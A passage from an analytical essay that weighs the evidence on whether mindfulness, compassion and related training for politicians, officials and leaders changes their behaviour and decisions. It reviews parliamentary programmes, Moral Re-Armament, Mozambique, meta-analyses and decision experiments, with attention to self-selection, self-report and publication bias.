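Other legislatures have followed Westminster's example, including those of Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and the Netherlands. *Enhancing politicians' attention through mindfulness practices* (Miller, 2026) reports that 77 people at the French National Assembly took a mindfulness-based stress reduction course between 2018 and 2021. They included 42 members of parliament, about 7% of the Assembly, and 31 assistants. Three researchers at the IÉSEG School of Management, working with a think tank that promotes mindfulness in politics, interviewed 12 of the participants.

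The French answers were much like the British ones. Participants said they concentrated better, set clearer priorities and were more comfortable with uncertainty, and one member said she now chose her battles. Participants also reported more trust between members of different parties. But one participant called the class a "bubble" that was "outside of political time", so the trust may not have extended beyond the class.

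The Swedish project is more ambitious because it sets out to study polarisation. Karen Brounéus, a psychologist and professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala, leads it with Camilla Sköld and Simonsson. Members of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, meet for an hour a week over six weeks to try different techniques and learn about the research behind them. A pilot round ended on 1 October 2025, and the organisers scheduled the next for January 2026. In Uppsala University's *Navigating affective polarization*, the project team describes the pilot as a proof of concept. The team does not seem to have published results by October 2026.

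Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Uppsala University's *Mindfulness as a tool to reduce political polarisation* cites randomised studies and research from the UK Parliament as showing that mindfulness can narrow this gap. However, the randomised studies tested ordinary voters, and the research in Parliament consists of the interviews above, in which nobody measured polarisation. The article also says that the Swedish course has attracted a good cross-section of members, but gives no numbers. Measuring how members feel about their opponents before and after the course would improve on the Westminster research, but the team would still need a comparison group.

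### EU officials and the Inner Green Deal

The programmes for EU officials address a catastrophic risk more directly, because their subject is climate change. In spring 2021, the Inner Green Deal, an organisation that runs such programmes, piloted a ten-week Climate Leadership Programme, which it designed and assessed with researchers at Lund University. The EU's training institute offered it to staff of several EU institutions. In *The Inner Green Deal*, its entry for the New European Bauhaus Prizes, the organisation said that its programmes had joined the standard catalogue for all EU staff. Officials can therefore take the course, but the listing doesn't show that many senior ones do.

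Wamsler, Osberg and colleagues used qualitative methods in *Revolutionising sustainability leadership and education* to analyse what this programme meant to participants. They wrote that evidence on whether such courses support sustainability was "vastly lacking". Their study can help explain how participants thought the course worked, but it can't estimate how much the course changed a directive or a budget.

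Two of the people who later led the Inner Development Goals initiative had the idea for their own course while taking the programme. The course ran online from February to April 2023 for over 100 leaders from government, business, civil society and universities in Albania, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Rwanda and Zambia. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for all of them to take part and for an opening event in Rwanda. Lund and the Inner Green Deal jointly published the evaluation summary by Wamsler, Janss and Bell (2023) in *Global Leadership for Sustainable Development (GLSD) Programme*.

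In *Towards an increasing institutionalization of inner development goals*, Wamsler and Janss retell the results of the course. Afterwards, 95% of participants reported working actively on more of the Sustainable Development Goals, and 97% said they would recommend the course. On average, 63% had begun to change how their organisations set priorities, trained staff or managed projects. These figures are self-reported, and Wamsler and Janss give no comparison group. Janss also helped to teach the course he was evaluating.

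Another weakness of the 63% figure is that it counts people who had started to bring "inner dimensions" into their organisation's work, for example by adding them to the tools for evaluating projects. A manager could do this without cutting any emissions. The figure mostly measures whether people who took a course in inner development went on to promote it, much as the British politicians did with *Mindful Nation UK*.

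### Moral Re-Armament

People were trying to improve the world by changing its leaders long before the mindfulness courses. Frank Buchman, an American Lutheran minister, launched Moral Re-Armament in 1938 out of an earlier Christian movement, the Oxford Group. Followers sat in silence each morning, wrote down thoughts that might be guidance from God, and tested their lives against absolute standards of honesty, purity, unselfishness and love. They then admitted their faults to others and apologised to people they had wronged.

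Buchman deliberately sought out powerful people, and he stated the theory of change bluntly. In a 1936 newspaper interview, he said that God could control a nation overnight through a dictator who surrendered to God. An autocrat's change of heart could matter a great deal, as the evidence on economic growth under autocrats also suggests. But in the same interview Buchman thanked heaven for Hitler as a defence against communism, so his years of listening for guidance had not made him a good judge of dictators.

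The movement's best claim to success is its part in reconciling France and Germany. From 1946 it held conferences in a former hotel at Caux, above Lake Geneva, and about 3,000 Germans and 2,000 French people attended in the first few years. Irène Laure, a French socialist who had been in the Resistance, almost left in 1947 when she found Germans there. She stayed, publicly asked them to forgive her hatred, and later toured Germany to speak. Konrad Adenauer came in 1948, the year before he became West German chancellor. Buchman also knew Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed in May 1950 that the two countries pool their coal and steel.

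In a chapter of *Religion, the Missing Dimension of Statecraft* (1994), the American strategist Edward Luttwak concluded that Moral Re-Armament made Schuman's plan easier to carry out, though it did not invent the plan, at a time when any delay could have been damaging. The visits, the friendships and the decorations that both governments gave Buchman are well documented, but Luttwak's judgement that the plan would have gone more slowly without him is hard to test.

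Other explanations are at least as strong. Jean Monnet, a French planning official, drafted the proposal with a small team. France needed German coal, the United States was pressing Schuman for a policy on Germany, and both governments feared the Soviet Union. Schuman had been born a German citizen and shared Adenauer's Catholicism and Christian Democratic politics, so he hardly needed Buchman's help to sympathize with Germans. Moral Re-Armament may have mattered more for trade unionists and for Socialist politicians such as Laure, whose support the plan also needed.

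### Meditation in Mozambique

Joaquim Chissano, president of Mozambique from 1986 to 2005, is the clearest case of a head of state taking up a practice and spreading it through his government. By most accounts he learned Transcendental Meditation in 1992. Practitioners sit with their eyes closed for about 20 minutes twice a day and silently repeat a mantra. Chissano introduced the practice to his family, his ministers and the armed forces, and the organisation that teaches it reports that many thousands of soldiers learned. He later credited the meditation with bringing political peace to his country.

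Chissano was willing to negotiate with the rebel movement Renamo before he learned to meditate. Church leaders had made contact with the rebels before talks began in Rome in 1990. The mediators there included Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay community. Both armies were exhausted, drought was causing famine in the countryside, and the end of the Cold War and the decline of apartheid had cut off both sides' foreign support. Chissano's government and Renamo signed a peace agreement in October 1992, ending a civil war that had killed around a million people. Meditation might have helped Chissano keep the peace afterwards, but there is no comparable country to test this against.

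The movement's teachers also claim that when enough people meditate together, crime and violence fall throughout the surrounding population, even among people who have never heard of the movement. Few scientists outside the movement accept this. If it were true, a leader's decisions would hardly matter, and it would make more sense to train a large crowd than a president.

### Why trained leaders can look wiser than they are

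Chissano was willing to negotiate before he began meditating, which illustrates a general problem called self-selection. People who choose a course differ from those who don't, and that difference can look like an effect of the course.

In a hypothetical parliament of 600, 200 members are careful and 400 are hasty. A careful member has an 80% chance of checking an alarming report before acting on it, and a hasty member has a 40% chance. A course that changes nobody enrols 30% of the careful members and 10% of the hasty ones. Half of the hasty participants then drop out.

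| Group | Careful members | Hasty members | How often they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 60 | 40 | 64% |
| Never enrolled | 140 | 360 | 51% |
| Finished the course | 60 | 20 | 70% |

Although the course had no effect, people who enrolled check 13 percentage points more often than people who never enrolled, and people who finished check 19 points more often. Testing people before and after the course doesn't entirely solve this. If an evaluator tests all 100 participants at the start and the remaining 80 at the end, the average rises from 64% to 70% without anyone improving. She has to compare the 80 with their own earlier scores, and even then they might have changed for another reason, such as the end of an election campaign.

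The bias can also make a course look less effective than it is. Several British politicians signed up for the course because they were under strain, and Tracey Crouch, a former sports minister, said depression had led her to it. If unusually stressed people enrol, trained politicians could look worse than their colleagues even when the course helps them.

Nobody has published a profile of the politicians who enrol, but there is some evidence about the public. Simonsson (2020), in *Meditative Practices*, found from a 2018 survey that Britons were more likely to have heard of mindfulness if they were women, had middle or high household incomes, or had voted to remain in the EU. Practice was spread more evenly, though it was more common among younger and middle-aged adults. Of the 18 politicians in the interview study, ten were Labour and four Conservative, although the Conservatives then had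 a large majority in the Commons. Labour members may have been more interested in the course, or more willing to talk about it.

Public accounts of meditation in business come mostly from people who succeeded. The investor Ray Dalio, for example, has long credited Transcendental Meditation with much of his success. Many other investors may have meditated and gone bankrupt, but they are rarely asked about it.

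The standard remedy is to assign places at random. The first staff course at Westminster filled its 20 places within ten minutes, and within an hour another 90 people were on the waiting list. If the organisers had drawn lots and tested everyone before and after the course, they would have had a small but fair trial.

### Who stays away and who leaves

British politicians who had trained told Ormston and Bristow that their colleagues had not done so because they had no time, did not think they needed it, or dismissed it as "airy-fairy" or "hocus pocus". Time is a serious obstacle, since 41% of MPs work more than 70 hours a week. Teachers said that members found it difficult to attend steadily because other business often pulled them out of a session at the last minute. The busiest people would matter most in a real emergency, and they are presumably the hardest to get into a class.

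The politicians who attend often have little direct control over catastrophic risks. More than half of those in the interview study had served most recently in the House of Lords, which can revise and delay laws but does not command the armed forces or run the economy. Their average age was 64. A few participants had been ministers, and a backbencher can become one, so the course may reach some future decision-makers by luck. An organiser who cared mainly about nuclear war would do better to start with the prime minister's office and the defence ministry.

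Many of the people who train then leave office at elections. Ormston and Bristow name nine sitting MPs among the course's participants and supporters. Six of them left the Commons at the July 2024 general election, less than a year after the report appeared. Five stood down and one lost his seat. Sweden's last election was on 13 September 2026, according to the Swedish parliament's website (Sveriges riksdag), so members who joined the January course faced voters within about eight months. Turnover also harms the research, because politicians who have left office are hard to follow up.

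A defender of these programmes could reply that former politicians often keep some influence, and that parliaments can train each new intake. Training each intake is reasonable, but it turns a cheap one-off course into a permanent service that has to win over sceptics after every election. Training officials and advisers may be better value. They don't stand for election, they prepare the options leaders choose from, and at Westminster more of them than politicians have already taken the course.

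## What the training changes in a person

Researchers have run well over a hundred randomised trials of mindfulness training that test the second link of the chain, a lasting change in the person. Few of the participants were leaders, and most trials relied on self-report questionnaires. The evidence is stronger for reduced stress than for improvement in any of the qualities that might matter in a crisis.

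### How mindfulness is supposed to work

In theory, the training first improves attention. Someone who keeps bringing her mind back to the breath repeatedly practices noticing that it has wandered, and should come to notice sooner. She can then use the same skill to notice anger before acting on it, which would explain the short pause that British politicians described after their course. She should also spend less time replaying quarrels and worrying, and so be less stressed and tired.

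*Does Leaders' Mindfulness Benefit Followers?* (Donald, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why mindfulness might make someone a better boss. The first is that people have limited energy for self-control, and a leader who reacts less has more left for her staff. The second is that a mindful leader should be more aware of what is going on inside and around her, and so act more in line with her own values. This second effect is reassuring only if her values are good.

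Urrila (2021) reviews 30 empirical studies of leaders in *From personal wellbeing to relationships* and repeats a similar warning from earlier critics that people who learn mindfulness only as a technique can use it to concentrate on harmful goals. She responds by defining a leader's practice as including the intention to improve the leader's own life and other people's. She therefore assumes the good intention, but a trial would have to show that the course produces it.

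The best-supported effect is on stress. *Mindfulness-based interventions in the workplace* (Lomas, 2019) pooled 35 trials and found that mindfulness lowered stress by 0.57 standard deviations (SD), a medium effect by convention. The average participant ended up less stressed than about 72% of the comparison group. Burnout fell by 0.36 SD, which is between a small and a medium effect. But the paper found no effect on emotion regulation, the ability that is supposed to stop a frightened or angry leader from acting too soon.

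Mindfulness courses also raise scores on mindfulness questionnaires. *Mindfulness-Based and Mindfulness-Informed Interventions at the Workplace* (Michaelsen et al., 2023) analysed 91 randomised trials. Mindfulness scores rose by 0.43 SD in the 39 trials that measured them, and participants' ratings of their own health rose by 0.40 SD in 25 trials. *Effectiveness of workplace interventions for health promotion* (2025), an overview of such analyses, rates the certainty of both results as low.

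It is less clear that the rise in mindfulness causes the other benefits. If it did, mindfulness should rise before them, or at least at the same time. In *A workplace mindfulness training program may affect mindfulness, well-being, health literacy* (2023), an exploratory study of senior managers in information technology, mindfulness rose significantly only at the later follow-up, after the other outcomes had improved. The study was not a randomised trial, so this order may be noise. But a course could easily reduce stress in other ways, for example by giving overworked people an uninterrupted hour each week.

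### Better than nothing, or better than another course?

Most trials compare mindfulness with a passive control group, usually people on a waiting list. This comparison favors mindfulness because people on the course also get a teacher's attention, the company of colleagues and a reason to expect improvement, which people on the waiting list do not. An active control group takes a different course, such as relaxation or exercise, so the comparison excludes the effects of whatever the two courses have in common.

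Vainre, Dalgleish and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness‐Based Programmes for Work Performance*, separated the two comparisons. They reviewed 99 randomised trials with 16,054 participants, mostly employees and students, and excluded residential retreats. The typical trial had about 90 people. Their main results follow.

| What the trials measured | Compared with | Weeks after the course | Trials | Effect (SD) |
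|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and quantity of assigned work | No course | Up to 4 | 22 | 0.25 |
| Quality and quantity of assigned work | Another course meant to help | Up to 4 | 4 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Quality and quantity of assigned work | No course | 5 to 24 | 13 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Cooperation and engagement | No course | Up to 4 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Cooperation and engagement | No course | 5 to 24 | 10 | 0.44 |
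| Cooperation and engagement | Another course meant to help | 5 to 24 | 4 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Adapting to change | No course | Up to 4 | 24 | 0.19 |
| Adapting to change | Placebo activity | Up to 4 | 6 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Adapting to change | Another course meant to help | Up to 4 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Adapting to change | No course | 5 to 24 | 15 | 0.28 |

Mindfulness training usually works better than no training, but there is little sign that it works better than other courses, and very few trials have made that comparison. For assigned work, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.30 SD to a gain of 0.55, so mindfulness could be clearly better or clearly worse than the alternatives. The gain of 0.16 in adapting to change is statistically significant, but it comes from three trials, and Vainre and colleagues did not correct for testing so many outcomes.

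Even when the comparison group took no course, results varied widely between trials. Performance on assigned work improved by an average of 0.25 SD, but Vainre and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between a loss of 0.51 SD and a gain of 1.01 SD. Face-to-face classes did better than apps and other self-paced formats. Students seemed to gain more than employees, although that difference could be due to chance.

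### Whether the effect lasts

The effect on assigned work had practically disappeared five to 24 weeks after the course, while the effects on cooperation and on adapting to change had not. The rows of the table draw on different trials, so they don't follow the same people over time. There is little evidence beyond 24 weeks. Only three trials measured assigned work that late, and the average effect was 0.08 SD.

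A few months is a long follow-up for a trial, but an MP who takes the course as a backbencher might become defence minister six years later. No trial in these reviews shows how much of the effect would remain by then. The effect would most plausibly last if the person kept practising. In one of the studies of leaders, those who practised more also improved more, but this may be partly because people who are already benefiting find it easier to continue.

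### How far to trust the trials

Vainre and colleagues rated 98 of their 99 trials at high risk of bias. In 61 of them, at least one of the researchers had designed or taught the programme. They also found 41 trials that researchers had registered more than three years earlier and never published. They rate their overall confidence in the evidence as very low.

Trials of mindfulness for mental health have the same problem. *Reporting of Positive Results in Randomized Controlled Trials of Mindfulness-Based Mental Health Interventions* (Coronado-Montoya et al., 2016) examined 124 published trials, of which 108 reported a positive result. Even if mindfulness worked as well as individual psychotherapy does for depression, with an effect of 0.55 SD, trials of these sizes should have produced only about 68 positive results. The most likely explanation is that researchers left disappointing trials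 unpublished or reported whichever outcomes came out well. Of 21 trials registered in advance, 13 were still unpublished two and a half years after they finished.

Pooling the published trials can't correct this. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared pooled results from existing studies with large new studies, whose analysis was fixed in advance, on 15 topics in psychology. Where the two disagreed, the pooled effect was on average about three times as large as the effect in the new studies. A sceptic might therefore divide the mindfulness results by two or three, which would turn 0.25 SD into roughly 0.1. That is a guess, because mindfulness was not among the topics tested and some of its literature may be less inflated than others, but it seems more reasonable than taking the published figures at face value.

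Meditation probably does have some benefit beyond the effects of expecting to improve and spending time with other people. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (2014) pooled 47 trials, most of which gave the comparison group a neutral activity, and still found reductions of 0.22 to 0.38 SD in anxiety and 0.23 to 0.30 SD in depression. It found no advantage over established treatments, but the trials making that comparison averaged only 37 people per group, too few to show that meditation works equally well.

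### Managers and leaders

Research on leaders is more limited. *What outcomes have mindfulness and meditation interventions for managers and leaders achieved?* (Donaldson-Feilder, Lewis and Yarker, 2018) found 19 studies with 761 participants in total. Only ten had a comparison group, and seven had ten participants or fewer. The programmes ranged from a four-and-a-half-day retreat to a three-year leadership course that included some meditation. In six studies, all the participants held senior positions.

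Ten of the 19 studies measured stress, and all ten reported that it fell. Some of the gains are hard to believe. In a trial of an eight-week course for British middle managers, Shonin and colleagues reported an effect of 2.16 standard deviations on depression, anxiety and stress, nearly four times the effect on stress that Lomas found across 35 trials. An effect that large would leave the average manager on the course better off than about 98% of the comparison group. Something other than meditation probably contributed to it.

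Donald and colleagues had more studies to draw on because they searched up to the end of 2024. They pooled 15 studies of mindfulness training for leaders, with 838 participants, and found that it improved leaders' behaviour towards their staff by 0.34 standard deviations. In the eight randomised trials, the improvement was 0.31 (margin of error 0.06 to 0.56). This behaviour is what management scholars call authentic or transformational leadership, which covers practices such as being open with staff, setting out a vision and recognising good work. These practices are good in a manager, but they don't rule out decisions such as taking a country to war.

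One of the newest studies is also one of the most relevant, because its participants were government officials. *Mindful leadership training for public administration executive staff* (Rueda-Sánchez, Navarro-Gil and colleagues, 2026) compared two courses for heads of service and section in the government of Aragón, in Spain. 41 of them took a 25-hour course in mindful leadership, and 24 took a 30-hour course in management skills. Six months later, changes in leadership, engagement with work, mindfulness and wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups. But the study was so small that it could reliably detect only effects of 0.73 SD or more, over twice the average effect that Donald and colleagues found.

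Rueda-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the mindfulness group tended to improve while the management group declined. Timing may explain the difference. The government advertised the management course in September 2019 and the mindfulness course in October 2021. If the management course started soon after it was advertised, its six-month follow-up fell in the first months of the pandemic, when officials had other reasons to feel worse. Participants were also not assigned to the courses at random, and the groups differed in mindfulness and wellbeing at the start.

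### Asking leaders about themselves

All the outcomes in Aragón came from questionnaires that the officials filled in about themselves. Such answers are reasonable evidence about stress, since nobody else knows how stressed a person feels, but much weaker evidence about how well someone listens or keeps her temper.

Self-ratings can mislead because a course can change what the questions mean to the person answering them. Suppose a minister gives herself four out of five for listening. In the third week she realises that she spends most conversations preparing her reply. She starts to listen better but judges herself by a stricter standard and lowers her score to three, so the course appears to have made her a worse listener. Another minister learns that good listeners pause before they speak. He starts pausing and raises his score to five, but his staff notice no difference.

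Participants may also report improvement because they want to please a teacher they like, or to feel that eight weeks of effort were worth it. People who believe in the method tend to look for improvement and find it. Mindfulness questionnaires are especially prone to these biases because they cover what the teacher has been recommending, such as noticing feelings without reacting to them. Comparing participants with people on a waiting list doesn't remove them, because the people on the list haven't had the lessons.

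Other people's ratings are a useful check on leaders' ratings of themselves. In 47 studies that measured how mindful leaders were, usually without training them, Donald and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between mindfulness and good leadership when leaders rated their own behaviour, and 0.21 when someone else rated it. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 14% with self-ratings and about 4% with other people's ratings. The first correlation is presumably higher partly because some people rate themselves favourably on every questionnaire.

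In the most telling of the training studies that Donaldson-Feilder and colleagues reviewed, Reitz and colleagues (2016) gave senior British managers an eight-week course and asked the managers to rate themselves and their colleagues to rate them. The managers thought they had become more resilient, and those who practised most also thought they collaborated better. But their colleagues' ratings didn't change significantly, and neither did the managers' scores on a test of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else). This was one of the few objective tests given to leaders in this research.

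Colleagues sometimes notice a change. After Wasylkiw and colleagues (2015) sent Canadian healthcare managers on a weekend retreat, people who knew the managers rated them as more open and readier to weigh opposing views, though no more ethical or self-aware. Colleagues aren't perfect judges either, since they often know who took the course. Self-reports also aren't always exaggerated. In Vainre and colleagues' review, the gain in assigned work was 0.25 SD in trials that relied on self-reports and 0.31 SD in trials that didn't.

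None of the 19 studies that Donaldson-Feilder and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to the people who worked for the trained leaders. Arendt, Pircher Verdorfer and Kugler (2019), in *Mindfulness and Leadership*, surveyed 98 followers of 34 leaders and found that followers were more satisfied with leaders who rated themselves as mindful. But the study didn't test any training, and considerate people may be more likely to describe themselves as mindful. Rupprecht, Falke and colleagues (2019), in *Mindful Leader Development*, interviewed 13 senior leaders who had finished a ten-week course, but none of their staff.

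### Compassion practice

Compassion practice is supposed to make concern for others more of a habit. By repeatedly wishing others well, a person learns to call up a warm feeling on purpose, even for people she would normally ignore or dislike. Teachers also hope she will be able to face other people's suffering without becoming so distressed that she turns away.

*A Meta-Analysis of Compassion-Based Interventions* (Kirby, Tellegen and Steindl, 2017) pooled 21 randomised trials with 1,285 participants and found that training raised compassion by about 0.55 SD. Ordinary mindfulness courses may do nearly as well, since Lomas found an increase of 0.42 SD in compassion and empathy. Both results rely heavily on self-reports, and the wish to give the right answer must be especially strong here, since few people who have spent two months learning to be compassionate will say they don't care about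 strangers.

There is almost no evidence on leaders. Halldorson and colleagues (2016) tested a handful of Canadian health and human services managers three times after a four-and-a-half-day retreat. The managers' compassion for themselves and others had not risen immediately after the retreat. It had risen at three months, but was no longer significantly higher at six. The analysis included only about five people and had no comparison group, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

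### Writing about oneself as "she"

The evidence for the third-person diary is better than one might expect for such a simple exercise. Describing a quarrel from an onlooker's point of view should make the writer less sure who was right or how it will end. With practice, she should start thinking about new conflicts the same way.

Grossmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Training for Wisdom*, in two experiments with a total of 555 Canadian and American adults. In the longer one, people wrote every day for a month about the day's most important experience, some in the third person and others in the first. By the end, those who wrote in the third person reasoned more wisely about conflicts with other people than they had at the beginning. They were humbler about what they knew, more open to different ways things might turn out, and readier to consider and combine other points of view.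 In the second experiment, which lasted a week, third-person writing again had an advantage over first-person writing, and also over writing with no instruction about pronouns.

This comparison is unusually fair because both groups did the same task for the same time and only the pronouns differed, so attention from a teacher or a break from work can't explain the result. The method is also nearly free, and a busy leader could do it in a car. But the participants were ordinary adults thinking about personal conflicts. A president might learn to see her brother's side of an argument and still not consider a hostile government's side, particularly if her advisers and voters would punish her for it.

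An older experiment suggests that people may not need a month of training. In *Interactive Minds* (1996), Staudinger and Baltes gave people a difficult problem in someone's life and asked some of them to first imagine what people whose advice they valued would say. This raised the wisdom scores of their answers as much as actually discussing the problem with someone they trusted did. Part of what looks like a wise character may therefore just be remembering to consult other people, at least in imagination. An adviser or a written procedure could remind a leader to do that when making a decision.

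### Moving up a stage

Coaches make the most ambitious claim for vertical development, which they say changes how a person makes sense of everything. The idea is that people become able to examine assumptions they once took for granted. In *Seven Transformations of Leadership* (2005), the consultant David Rooke and the management scholar William Torbert describe seven stages. An "expert", for example, tries to win by knowing best, while an "achiever" will listen to criticism if it helps to reach a goal. A "strategist" can question the goal itself and see how other people's assumptions differ from her own. Rooke and Torbert put 38% of managers at the expert stage, 30% at the achiever stage and only 4% at the strategist stage.

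To find out someone's stage, assessors ask the person to complete 36 sentences with openings such as "A good leader…". Trained scorers then judge how complex the answers are. This is better than asking people how wise they are, because the right answer is less obvious. But someone who writes well may seem to be a more complex thinker than she is, and someone who has just taken a course on the stages will know roughly what a strategist would write.

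Rooke and Torbert's main evidence that the stages matter is a study of ten chief executives who were trying to transform their companies with the help of consultants. The five who tested as strategists all succeeded over four years, as did two of the other five. If stage made no difference, all five strategists would still be among the seven successes by chance one time in 12. The study also compares people who were already at different stages, so it can't show that moving someone up a stage would improve results. Nor does success in the study imply lower catastrophic risk, since a company can transform itself into something more dangerous.

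Advocates such as the leadership researcher Nick Petrie argue that ordinary training teaches skills but doesn't change how people think, whereas practices such as meditation can. Donaldson-Feilder and colleagues looked for evidence of this, but none of the measures they list is a sentence-completion test. The closest evidence is a study of business students by Kuechler and Stedham, which found signs of "transformational learning" in the written work of over 82% of the class. The students were writing journals and evaluations for a course meant to transform them, so they knew what their teachers hoped to read. To show that a programme moves leaders up a stage, researchers would need to test them before and after, use scorers who don't know which answers came from trained leaders, and compare them with leaders on another demanding course.

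### When meditation does harm

Meditation can also make people feel worse. *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias et al., 2020) reviewed 83 studies and estimated that about 8% of people had an adverse event, most commonly anxiety or depression. The figure was 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies, a gap that probably has a lot to do with how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events.

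For *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, Britton and colleagues (2021) interviewed 96 people about adverse effects after they had taken one of three versions of an eight-week mindfulness course. Of these, 58% reported at least one unpleasant effect of meditating, and between 6% and 14%, depending on the definition, had bad effects that lasted. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have had similar problems without the course. An unpleasant effect can also be minor, or part of the method, since the course asks people to stop avoiding painful feelings.

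Calm might also reduce motivation. *Mind the Silver Bullet Thinking* (2019), a study of managers and their subordinates, cites research in which mindfulness made people less motivated to do a task. Lower motivation might be welcome in a leader about to order an attack, but not in one who has to spend ten years pushing through a climate policy.

For most leaders, as for most people, these risks are probably small enough to accept. They matter more for the few whose state of mind is a safety concern. A long silent retreat is harder on people than a weekly class, and a head of government can't easily take a month off if a retreat leaves her anxious or sleepless. A sensible programme would first screen for past mental illness, start with short practices, and make it easy to stop.

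## Whether mindfulness and compassion training change choices

A leader can become calmer and still make the same decisions. Psychologists and economists have tested whether training changes choices by teaching mindfulness or compassion practices to students, employees and online volunteers, then giving them decisions to make. Mindfulness training has affected people's choices much less reliably than their stress. Compassion training has a better record of making people generous, though mostly in small studies. A few experiments suggest that mindfulness alone can make some people less helpful.

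### Giving up on a bad investment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. People often continue with a bad project because they have already put so much into it, and governments do the same with wars when leaders insist that soldiers must not have died in vain. If meditation weakened this habit, a trained leader might pull out of a failing campaign before it got worse.

*Debiasing the Mind through Meditation* (Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that mindfulness training changes choices. In its experiments, people listened to a recording of about 15 minutes that either guided them to focus on their breathing or told them to let their minds wander. They then read about a business decision in which someone had already spent a lot of money. Those who had meditated were more willing to disregard the earlier spending, apparently because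 they thought less about the past and future and felt less bad.

A writer for The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that letting the mind wander might have made the bias worse, in which case meditation would look helpful even if it had no effect. Hafenbrack and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no group that neither meditated nor let their minds wander. Participants also made their choice straight after the recording, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

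The experiments may not have measured the sunk-cost effect. In the classic test, Arkes and Blumer (1985) told one group that a company had spent $9 million of the $10 million it needed to develop a plane when a rival brought out a better one. About 85% said they would spend the last million. A second group faced much the same choice, but with nothing already spent, and only 17% would have gone ahead. The sunk-cost effect is the difference between the two groups. Without the second group, researchers can't tell whether meditation makes people ignore past spending or makes them more willing to drop any unpromising project.

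*Mindfulness and decision making* (Schmitzer-Torbert, 2020) tried to separate resistance to sunk costs from a general reluctance to put more resources into a failing course of action. It compared people who were already more or less mindful. The more mindful were fairly consistently less willing to invest further, but the link between mindfulness and resistance to sunk costs was less consistent. The difference could matter a lot for a leader, since someone readier to drop anything unpromising might abandon a slow but useful policy as well as a losing war.

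Striking results from a single short session also deserve some suspicion. The psychologist Ellen Langer uses "mindfulness" in a different sense, for actively noticing new things, without any meditation. One trial reported that a brief online exercise of this kind greatly improved people's performance on various tests of bias. In *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in two considerably larger studies, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found no improvement in bias or even in mindfulness. This doesn't refute the sunk-cost result, since the exercise was different, but a large repeat of the meditation experiment with Arkes and Blumer's second group would be more useful than another small study.

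### Facing unwelcome information

Leaders sometimes avoid reports that would worry them or prove them wrong. Mindfulness might help, because someone who can put up with an unpleasant feeling has less reason to avoid whatever causes it.

Ash, Sgroi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness reduces information avoidance*, recruited 261 people in Britain who did not already meditate. For 14 days, half followed a 15-minute guided meditation, while the other half listened to relaxing music introduced by the same instructor. Afterwards, participants said whether they would want to know potentially upsetting facts in 13 hypothetical situations. Stress fell by the same amount in both groups, so relaxation can't explain any difference in their answers.

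The meditators were about 0.25 standard deviations more willing to receive information. If meditation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Ash and colleagues described the result as statistically significant in an earlier draft but left those words out of the published abstract. The effect appeared mainly in questions about money and personal matters, with little sign of it in questions about health.

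*Populated Pre-Analysis Plan* (Shreekumar and Vautrey, 2026) reports a much bigger trial that offered people real information. The trial assigned 2,384 people either to a free licence for the meditation app Headspace or to a waiting list, and paid some of those with a licence to use it. Participants could later ask for up to four links: a life-expectancy calculator, a list of risk factors for dementia, an estimate of the chance that automation would replace their job, and a calculator of financial risk in retirement. People on the waiting list refused 45% of the links. Access to the app raised this rate by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

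That is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Ash and colleagues reported. A fall of 0.25 standard deviations would have lowered the share of links refused by at least six percentage points, which is outside the margin of error. Participants in the two trials did somewhat different things, and those with the app alone averaged just under five minutes of meditation a day over the first four weeks, so more meditation might still work. But the app clearly had some effect. After four weeks, participants scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than the waiting list on a combined measure of anxiety, depression and stress, and their mindfulness scores rose. Yet they were no more willing to look at bad news, including bad news about money, where Ash and colleagues had found most of their effect.

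### Attention, planning and risk

In *Mindfulness Training, Cognitive Performance and Stress Reduction*, Charness, Le Bihan and Villeval (2023) studied 149 employees of three large companies in France. The study used self-reports as well as tasks that paid participants according to how well they did, a method economists prefer to self-reports. The trained group took eight sessions of mindfulness and positive psychology over three months. Compared with a control group, they reported much less stress and said they were more mindful and more flexible in their thinking. Most of the significant effects were still there three months later.

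Participants improved significantly on only one of eight paid tasks, a game against a computer that rewards thinking several moves ahead. With eight tests, the chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed is about one in three. Charness and colleagues are more encouraged that seven of the eight results moved in the right direction, which would happen less than 4% of the time if each were a separate coin toss. But the results weren't independent, because the same people did all eight tasks, and anyone who was more alert on the day would tend to do better on several. Combined scores did show some benefit. The study is best read as weak evidence for a small improvement in concentration and planning, and we can't tell how much of it came from the mindfulness rather than the positive psychology.

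Other trials have found even less. Alem, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Mind training, stress and behaviour*, gave about half of 139 people four weeks of mindfulness training and showed the rest historical documentaries. The training reduced stress, but there was only weak evidence that it changed people's risk-taking, patience or how well they looked after their health.

In Shreekumar and Vautrey's study, people with the app did no better than people on the waiting list on the Stroop test, which involves naming the colour of a word while ignoring what it spells. They found about 1.6% more errors in a proofreading task, but that difference could be due to chance. In another task, participants could bet on the majority result of three coin tosses. Before betting, they could ask for the result of the first toss, the size of a bonus that was already theirs, or the age of the world's oldest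 tree. Only the result of the first toss could help them bet. About 71% of people on the waiting list asked for it, and people with the app were, if anything, slightly less likely to.

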